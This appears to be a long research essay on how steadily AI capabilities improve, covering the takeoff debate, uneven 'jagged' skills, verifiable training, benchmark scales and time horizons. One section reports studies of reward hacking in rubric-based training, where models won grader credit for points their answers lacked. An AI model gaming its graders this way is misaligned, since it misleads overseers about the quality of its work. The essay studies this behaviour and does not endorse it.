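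The opposite happens with *substitutes*. Suppose the idea saves 1,000 units of computation, perhaps because a programmer has written down some rules of chess strategy that the machine would otherwise have to work out. With a budget of 1,000 units, this is as good as doubling the budget and adds about 0.3 points. With a budget of a million, it is like a 0.1 per cent increase, which is too small to notice. By then, steady growth in computing power has made the idea mostly unnecessary, so progress stays smooth even if people overlook it.

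An idea can also multiply the value of computing power by a fixed amount, which makes it worth the same number of points whenever it arrives. Christiano's estimate for the transformer, the network design used in most language models, is roughly of this kind. In the conversation with his colleagues, he guessed that an older design, with ongoing fixes, needs about three times as much computing power to model language as well as the transformer does. That difference is worth about half a point on the invented scale above. Yudkowsky asked whether the two designs converge at large enough scales. Christiano expected that careful adjustments would let the older one "keep up for longer", which leaves open whether it eventually falls far behind.

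Ngo was very uncertain, but his best guess was that ideas and computing power were substitutes when programmers put a lot of specialised knowledge into their systems, and have become complements because researchers now look mainly for ways to use more computing power. If he is right, ordinary technologies aren't a good guide to AI. He would prefer comparisons with fields where an essential resource has also become exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing.

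### What each side predicts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky predicted that some trends in a large enough collection would break upwards, but he wouldn't predict that any particular trend with two years of data was about to break. His most specific forecast was that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best people at it, as he thinks happened with Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected this transition to take years rather than decades.

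Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In early 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Simon Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google's and OpenAI's models both scored 35 points out of 42 and solved the same five of the six problems.

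Yudkowsky had thought this result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should at least double the odds in favour of the views behind his forecast. But the forecast may not have had much behind it, since Christiano had warned in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had thought carefully about the question. It also isn't clear that progress jumped. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that Google's system had already solved a fairly hard problem from that year's American olympiad by May, and that older models had seemed close to doing so. AI reached the gold standard sooner than Christiano expected, but weaker systems led up to it.

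Christiano predicts that a leading developer's models will become more useful in fairly even steps, once you account for how much more computing power and research went into each. Some releases will look like jumps because the company waited longer or spent more. He thinks many abilities seemed to arrive together between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 because OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3. He expects the first version of a new method to be too weak to matter much. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would quickly reach an income of less than $10 million a year, which would then double every year.

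Yudkowsky also expects most releases to look ordinary, and said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. But he thinks that sooner or later one model could become capable in many domains at once, including some that nobody had trained it for, when no earlier model had managed even a tenth as much. Such a jump might come from research that most of the industry was ignoring. Christiano would count it against his own view if the jump happened at a company already spending heavily on the same problem. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is an obvious case to check. If Ngo is right that ideas and computing power are now complements, the jump will be bigger the longer developers take to find the idea behind it.

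## Why progress might stay uneven because developers train on what they can measure

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens when developers optimise for usefulness. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo worries about *capabilities misspecification*, meaning that developers can't aim at usefulness very accurately. People choose the broad outline of a modern AI system, but a training algorithm determines nearly everything else, and Ngo expects that by default the system's abilities won't be quite what developers wanted.

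Progress can stay uneven because good feedback is hard to give or a realistic practice environment is hard to build. Developers may then train on whatever is easiest to measure and seems to need high intelligence, and hope that the skills carry over to other work. Ngo gives GPT-3, which learned by predicting text, as an example.

Christiano says such failures haven't affected the field as a whole. Ngo replies that cases of AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended were isolated too, yet many researchers expected them to become more serious as systems grew more sophisticated. He expects the same of misspecified abilities, but admits that simple tasks in simple environments might turn out to be enough.

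When Ngo wrote this in 2020, developers hardly used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to train language models. By 2025 it had become the "de facto new major stage" of training, according to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025). This makes the worry more concrete, because if the most effective training method needs tasks that are easy to check, skills that are easy to check should improve faster than others.

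### From a check to a skill

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at proving theorems. The model makes sixteen attempts at one problem, and a program that checks proofs accepts four of them. Each accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and each rejected one earns 0. In a common version of the method, the algorithm then gives every attempt a score:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

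The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof scores about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the four accepted proofs more likely and the steps in the twelve rejected ones less likely.

If all sixteen attempts fail, or all sixteen succeed, every reward equals the average and the algorithm learns nothing from the problem.

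Suppose the developer wants a model to get better at business strategy, and the model writes sixteen plans for a chain of bakeries. The chain can follow only one of them, and the result will take years and depend heavily on luck. If good plans succeed 55 per cent of the time and mediocre ones 45 per cent, the developer would need about 200 trials of each for the expected difference in success rates to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. People could rate the plans more quickly, but they would favour plans that look good, which may not be the ones that work.

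The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. He lists five properties that affect this, and the two examples differ on all of them.

| Property | Code with thorough tests | A business strategy |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes | Often not, even afterwards |
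| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | No |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly | Weakly, because of luck |
| The check can rank answers | Yes, by the share of tests they pass | Only roughly |

Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to check. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also points out that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it were hard to check. Solved benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of work. AI might be improving at strategy too, but hardly anyone would have a good way to measure it.

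### Where the term "jagged" came from

AI was already uneven before developers relied on this kind of training. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, introduced the idea of a jagged border around what AI can do. Among tasks that people find equally hard, AI can do some but not others, and people can't easily tell which.

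The researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Across 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, such as thinking up and marketing a new product, consultants who used it completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work than those without it.

The researchers gave other consultants a brand strategy case that they had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The case depended on subtle clues in interview notes as well as figures in a spreadsheet. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5 per cent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also received advice on how to use the model. Because the researchers chose the case this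 way, the result doesn't show how common such tasks were in consulting.

GPT-4 came out before the first reasoning models, so heavy training on checkable tasks probably doesn't explain its weaknesses. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention that generating ideas was unexpectedly easy for AI and basic mathematics was hard, which is the opposite of what ease of checking would predict. Mathematics has since become one of AI's best subjects. That fits the view that developers can improve a skill enormously once they can check it, but the earlier pattern also suggests that AI would be uneven in some way however it was trained.

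### Why the unevenness might last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of a policy research centre at Georgetown University suggests four reasons why AI might stay uneven. She disagrees with people who treat this unevenness, or "jaggedness", as a passing phase. Some of them expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a person working from home can do.

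The most familiar reason for uneven progress is that some tasks are easier to check than others. One of her examples is event planning, where it is hard to say exactly what the reward should be.

Jobs also differ in whether anyone can write down the context they depend on. A programmer's code is already text, so an AI can read it. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the centre's finances through several awkward university websites. Some of the written guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. Toner bets that anyone who built an AI to do this job would have to start again for the next institution.

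In some settings, people also have a reason to make AI fail. Models can still be tricked into misbehaving by people who put in the effort. This matters far more to an army, whose enemy has every reason to try, than to a scientist who uses AI for research and has nobody trying to make it fail.

Toner's last reason why progress might stay uneven is physical work, which she thinks is harder to separate from mental work than it looks. Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work, and builds different ones. A scientist with decades of experience could advise him over a video call, so the advice would count as a mental task. She doubts that an AI with no experience of tinkering could give equally good advice.

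Physical work is hard for AI partly because it, too, is hard to check. In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy writes that an AI can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Work at a chemist's bench allows very little of this. The university websites are a different problem, because even a perfect grader wouldn't give the AI the missing information.

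Uneven progress can still be fast. Toner says AI could stay jagged and still be very disruptive in the short run and surpass people at most or all things in the long run. She compares it to mixing hot and cold fluid. The temperature will even out eventually, but hot and cold swirls can last a long time, and a lot depends on what happens in the meantime.

Coey (2026) suggests in *On Jaggedness* that an AI with only the knowledge of 1904 might reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 and still be worse than the best human at selling business software. Coey adds that if AI is very uneven, it will be far better than people at most things by the time its worst skill reaches human level. Anyone who waits for its weak spots to disappear before taking AI seriously will therefore wait too long.

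### Why demand might fill the gaps

Developers lose money where their models are weak. Suppose a company's model writes excellent code but poor contracts. Every law firm is a potential customer, and as rivals catch up in coding, the next million dollars of training will earn more in law than in code. The company buys contracts to train on and pays lawyers to write practice problems. It then does the same for accounting, and eventually for the rest of the economy. Where its measure of usefulness is wrong, it will find out from complaints and lost sales.

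In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy says AI's abilities are uneven because they depend on both whether a skill is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. Fields with more economic value get more practice environments, and some checkable skills get none because nobody would pay for them. Where the big developers aren't interested, another company can build its own practice tasks and train a model on them.

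The recent record also supports this view. In 2021 AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic, and it wrote only short pieces of code that a person had to check. By 2025 it could write code on its own, and by 2026 it was settling conjectures that had been open for decades. Many of its best skills today are in areas where it was nearly useless five years earlier. The simplest extrapolation is that AI will learn to do many of the things it now does badly. If it improved only at what it already does well, that would break with the pattern so far.

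Arithmetic, code and proofs are easy to check, so these examples fit equally well with the view that progress depends on what developers can measure. Other improvements fit it less well. In 2023, people got much better results from a model if they knew special ways of wording a request. Those tricks now make little difference, even though no simple program can check whether a model has understood what somebody meant. Coey notes that AI has also made steady progress at producing language and at social understanding. Models can learn much of this by imitating text, without anyone checking the results. The skills most likely to stay weak are those that are hard to check and poorly recorded in writing, such as knowing which official to phone.

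Fixing a weakness that people complain about doesn't always fix related ones. Karpathy recalls that models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", and thinks developers have since patched this. But in April 2026, leading models that could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines still advised someone who wanted to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away.

Customer demand also leads developers to fix a weakness only if customers can see it. On the brand strategy case, Dell'Acqua and colleagues rated answers for coherence as well as correctness. The average coherence rating was 5.9 for consultants without AI, 6.9 for those with GPT-4 and 7.3 for those who also had advice on using it. Both groups with GPT-4 were wrong more often than the group without it, even though their answers seemed more coherent. A customer who chose a strategy adviser by coherence would have rewarded the worse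 one, and a developer who listened to that customer would have trained the model in the wrong direction.

### Replacing checks with graders

Developers can also make work easier to check. Wei points out that a maths problem is trivial to mark once somebody has written an answer key. Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of AI judges to grade writing. The usual method is a rubric, which an AI grader applies one criterion at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, presents it as a way to reach the "vast majority of real-world tasks", for which no program can verify the answer.

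Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about current medicines, and takes off 4 for recommending a dangerous drug. The reward is the points an answer earns divided by the 8 available. An answer that only advises emergency care gets 5/8, and one that also recommends the drug gets 1/8. The training algorithm can use these numbers just as it uses a proof checker's verdicts.

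The graders can be cheap. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of AI graders. Models trained with one inexpensive grader scored, on average, within about one point out of 100 of those trained with the best grader, and achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement. The inexpensive grader cost about 45 cents per thousand medical tasks, compared with $133 for one of the leading models that judged the final results. Training with very weak graders sometimes made a model worse.

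Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model with a weak grader and looked at the criteria that the grader newly credited it with meeting. In medicine, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these credits at first, rising to 65 per cent during training. For example, the weak grader would give credit for two required points when the answer contained only one. With a strong grader, the share rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

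Using a strong grader still didn't solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Plesner and colleagues used rubrics both to train their model and to judge the results, so they couldn't easily detect faults that the rubrics left out. The two studies suggest that it is easier to train a model to satisfy a rubric than to write a rubric that captures good work. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, which might behave differently.

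Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that open-ended questions produce vague rubrics. Just narrowing the question can introduce made-up references that no model can verify, so every answer fails and the algorithm again has nothing to learn from. The researchers instead rewrite the question and the rubric together around a concrete scenario. This helps, but it moves the training a little further from the open-ended question a customer would ask.

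### A refutation or a different target

Capabilities misspecification casts doubt on only one premise of Christiano's argument, that developers select for usefulness. If they instead select for proxies they can measure, Christiano would still be right that AI improves steadily at what developers select for, such as writing proofs and working code. But event planning, which those proxies don't capture, might stay weak for years and then improve suddenly, as culture did in our ancestors.

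The argument would face a more serious problem if the skills that developers do train were erratic too, which could happen if a trained skill depended on an untrained one. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a neural network learned to predict the category of the next board in a series. That category depended partly on a sum the network could work out from the current board. The network learned the sum only as a by-product, and its patchy grasp of the sum explained some, but not all, of the patchiness in its predictions. The experiment concerns how uneven a skill is rather than how fast it improves, but it shows that an untrained skill can make a trained one less reliable.

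Someone could tell these readings apart by tracking a skill, such as drafting contracts, from before developers start training on it until several years afterwards. If Christiano is right that selection makes progress steady, the skill may improve erratically at first and surge when training begins, but it should then improve steadily. If it still leaps and stalls after years of heavy, direct training, he is wrong about selection, whatever developers select for. If it improves steadily from the start, that would suggest that companies had kept usefulness growing steadily despite their imperfect measures, as Christiano originally expected.

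The test requires knowing when the training began, which companies seldom publish. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many people assumed this was part of a general improvement. In the talk that Sequoia Capital hosted, Karpathy instead attributes it to somebody at OpenAI deciding to add a huge amount of chess to the training data.

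## What a straight line means on each scale of capability

Whether progress in a skill looks steady can depend on how we measure it. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps in ten | Whole answers correct |
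|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If you count a model's wrong steps, the biggest improvement comes early, when it goes from five mistakes to two. The same model looks hopeless to someone counting whole answers until it gets about 80 per cent of the steps right, when its score suddenly starts to climb. A teacher might care about the steps, but a customer who can't tell which step is wrong cares whether the whole answer is right.

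### The dispute over emergent abilities

For several years researchers argued over whether language models acquire abilities suddenly or only seem to because of how people score them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but a version with 13 billion weights did clearly better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better. If abilities arrive like this, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

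In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Their reasoning is the same as in the table above, with tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) in place of steps. When they scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens instead of correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also tested the models on many more problems and found that even the smallest model got some right. Smaller tests can miss this, because a model that answers one problem in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of a hundred.

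Schaeffer and his co-authors then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. One is multiple-choice marking, where a model whose probability for the right option rises from 10 to 30 per cent still gets no marks if a wrong option stands at 35 per cent. They also made a jump appear in networks that reconstruct images, by counting only the images whose error fell below a cut-off.

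Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that models were getting better at predicting the right answer before their scores rose. But they thought this was at best part of the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that sudden abilities are impossible.

Later work found some thresholds that remain under a continuous metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four tests of exam questions and mathematics, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these tests showed the same threshold under continuous metrics. Scores climbed gradually past the threshold, so the rate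 of progress changed sharply but the scores themselves didn't jump.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the same training hundreds of times from different random starting points. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do it and one that mostly couldn't, and the groups stayed distinct under a continuous metric. As models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they may see a leap where the average of many runs would show a slope. (Models with only a single layer never succeeded, so there was also a real threshold.)

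Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability a model gave to the right continuation stayed very low for most of its training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at a different time in each run, though earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on. Transplanting the new patterns into the copy saved just before the jump recovered most of the skill.

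*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. The remaining cases do little to weaken Christiano's claim, because they mostly involve narrow skills in small models. Useful work draws on thousands of skills, and if each appears suddenly but at a different time, overall usefulness can still rise smoothly. Averages over many tests do look smooth. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models on twelve benchmarks, in which scores had a correlation of about −0.95 with the models' error in predicting text. The sudden appearance of a skill would matter more if a valuable job couldn't be done without that particular skill.

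### How Epoch AI builds its index

Even when a task has only one step, steady gains in ability don't produce steady gains in score. *Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between a person's ability and the difficulty of the question. The usual formula is an S-shaped *logistic curve*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

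Suppose a company's models start four units below the difficulty of a test and gain exactly one unit of ability a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 98% |

The score rises by 10 points in the first two years, 76 in the next four and 10 in the last two. On a graph this looks like a breakthrough followed by a stall, although ability improved at the same rate throughout.

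The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Its formula includes a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. Only the scores are known in advance, so a computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit them, along with a range of uncertainty.

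The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 88 per cent on an easy test and 12 per cent on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. The model's capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's, so the hard test is four units harder. A new model that scores 50 per cent on the hard test has a capability equal to that test's difficulty, so it is two units more capable than the old model, even if it never takes the easy test.

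The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big a unit is. The predictions stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models by convention, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale puts water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5 isn't 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 15°C isn't 50 per cent hotter than 10°C.

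A gap in ECI points between two models is meaningful because the formula implies that, on any one benchmark, each ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. That factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML, which has a shallow slope of 0.08, and about 8 for ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI rates the two benchmarks as equally difficult, but a model must gain about 35 points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

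Epoch AI suggests that a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the ECI scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI. When Epoch launched the index, for instance, the length of task a model could do roughly doubled with each five-point gain.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

That length comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the AI takes.

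METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very slow attempts.) An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *β* is a slope and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, compares it with item response theory. However, METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, instead of estimating it from the models' results.

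If the slope is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model succeeds at 88 per cent of half-hour tasks and 12 per cent of eight-hour ones. Its success rate reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 46 minutes or less. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely give the model two-hour tasks.

Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months.

| Year | Time horizon | Gain over the year | Doublings since the start |
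|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 2 |
| 2 | 16 hours | 12 hours | 4 |
| 3 | 64 hours | 48 hours | 6 |

This growth is exponential when measured in hours and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space. The formula measures ability as the logarithm of the horizon, so a model that gains two units of ability a year is one whose horizon quadruples every year.

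When the horizon doubles, the model does as well on tasks twice as long, within the kinds of task METR uses. These are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. The people METR times are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced employee might finish it much sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

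Long horizons are hard to estimate because there are few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the estimates also depend more and more on the choice of statistical model. When METR corrected one mistake in its method, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

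Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming equal difficulty. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would get through the first range quickly and then seem to slow down. How long a task takes a person can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial problems, yet quickly does other things that would take a person a very long time.

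### Whether capability has a vertical axis at all

Two essays from 2026 argue that people read far too much into graphs of AI progress. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) observes that a typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and whoever assembles it can stretch or squeeze the scale without meaning to. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of a benchmark's 300 maths problems, AI may have got much better at maths, or the model may have learned one trick that all 60 required. Lizka has more faith in measures with natural units, such as time horizons or an agent's profits. Lizka also doubts that combining many benchmarks cancels out their distortions, since twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may be worth only three independent pieces of evidence.

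Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure is good enough to establish that AI progress is speeding up, because that requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. A rough measure is enough for ranking. Someone who gets six maths questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50 per cent better.

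For the ECI, Lewis's complaint is that the size of the intervals comes from a logistic curve that Epoch AI assumed when it could have assumed another. Epoch AI also assumed that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data would show only how the models rank. Someone could then stretch the upper end of the scale, adjust the curves of the harder benchmarks to match, and turn a straight line into a steepening one that fits the scores equally well.

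Hours have a real zero and a familiar meaning, but Lewis thinks measuring capability in hours gives absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. The exponential growth in time horizons would then reflect how people slow down on hard problems, and the underlying improvement in AI could be roughly linear.

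One reply is that scales built in different ways agree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used an early version of the index to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest, where the index accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. The index would be unlikely to predict another group's measurements this well if it were an accident of its formula.

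The agreement between the two scales is good evidence that both track something real and usually put models in the right order. It doesn't show which is closer to usefulness, because the index is linear in the logarithm of the horizon, so when the index rises at a constant rate, the horizon grows exponentially. Lewis also suspects that the scales share a distortion. Newer benchmarks and METR's longer tasks both involve more multi-step reasoning, and both seem to separate similar models more sharply than older or shorter tests do, so both scales could exaggerate the same speed-up.

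A better reply is that a scale doesn't have to measure capability "itself" if it predicts something people care about. If every five ECI points saved a firm another ten hours of work a week, usefulness to that firm would be linear in ECI. If every five points *doubled* the hours saved, usefulness would be exponential in ECI. Either result would be a fact about the world that didn't depend on anyone's choice of curve. Lewis accepts much of this, and considers economic measures the least bad ones available. Christiano's claim was about usefulness, so an argument that "general capability" has no proper scale doesn't refute it.

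### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale can stretch some parts of a record and squeeze others, but it can't create a gap if the change is continuous and keeps models in the same order. If slightly weaker models came before every strong one when measured in ECI points, the same is true when measured in hours. Christiano's claim that there won't be jumps therefore mostly holds on either scale, because it rests on the idea that somebody will build a slightly worse system first.

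The size of a jump depends on the scale. Suppose a time horizon doubles every year and has gone from one hour to eight in three years, an average gain of 2⅓ hours a year. The next doubling adds eight hours in one year, which is about 3.4 years of progress at the earlier average rate. AI Impacts' method would therefore record a jump of 2.4 years if it assumed a straight-line trend in hours. On a logarithmic scale there would be no jump. A big enough leap would show up on both scales. If the horizon went from eight hours to 800 in one release, that would be more than six years' progress even on the logarithmic scale.

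All-or-nothing measures are an exception, because they aren't continuous and can make smooth progress look like a jump. The jump may only reflect poor scoring, as it sometimes did in the dispute over emergent abilities. But if customers will pay only for a complete, error-free answer, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that tracks usefulness.

A constant rate is much more sensitive to the choice of scale. A straight line stays straight if you multiply the scale by a constant or add a constant to it, but almost any other change bends it. Christiano may have meant equal gains for each doubling of computing power, but these are equal gains per year only while computing power doubles at regular intervals. A straight line in ECI points or in the logarithm of time horizons can't confirm that usefulness grows at a constant rate until somebody works out how much useful work each step adds.

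## Whether different skills improve together

Epoch AI can sum up a model's abilities in one number, the ECI, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This correlation could result from how AI works. If so, a developer who trains on what is easy to measure may also improve many unmeasured skills, and the worry about proxies is much weaker. But the correlation could also just reflect where developers have spent their money, in which case skills that nobody pays for may lag far behind.

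### One large component and one small one

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI. This method reduces a large table of scores to a few weighted sums, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If every benchmark measured something separate, no single component would capture much of the variation.

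Burnham used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science, 0.23 for a test of software engineering and 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. A model's position on this component is therefore something like its average across all the tests. Psychologists call such a component a *general factor*, and they also find one in people's scores on intelligence tests.

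Burnham filled the table's many gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This may make the scores look a little more orderly than they are.

The second component was barely bigger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for two vision tests and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-ranked models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham calls it "Claudiness". He thinks Anthropic deliberately made Claude this way by concentrating on coding agents. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models are still unusually good at software, but that the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

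### Models that are years apart

Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. (The page's methods note swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) So a model's rank on one coding test predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

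Skills can be correlated just because models get better over time. Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills by 10 points a year each through separate work, and individual models land above or below the trend at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the two skills would be about 0.92 among models released over six years, but about 0.25 among models released within a single year. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

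In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models with scores on the same five tests and found that a single general factor explained 90 per cent of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, a general factor still explained 77 per cent of the remaining variance, so the passage of time accounts for only a small part of the pattern. The general factor also seemed to weaken once reasoning models arrived, falling from 92 per cent of the variance to 64 per cent on a set of four tests, but the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models.

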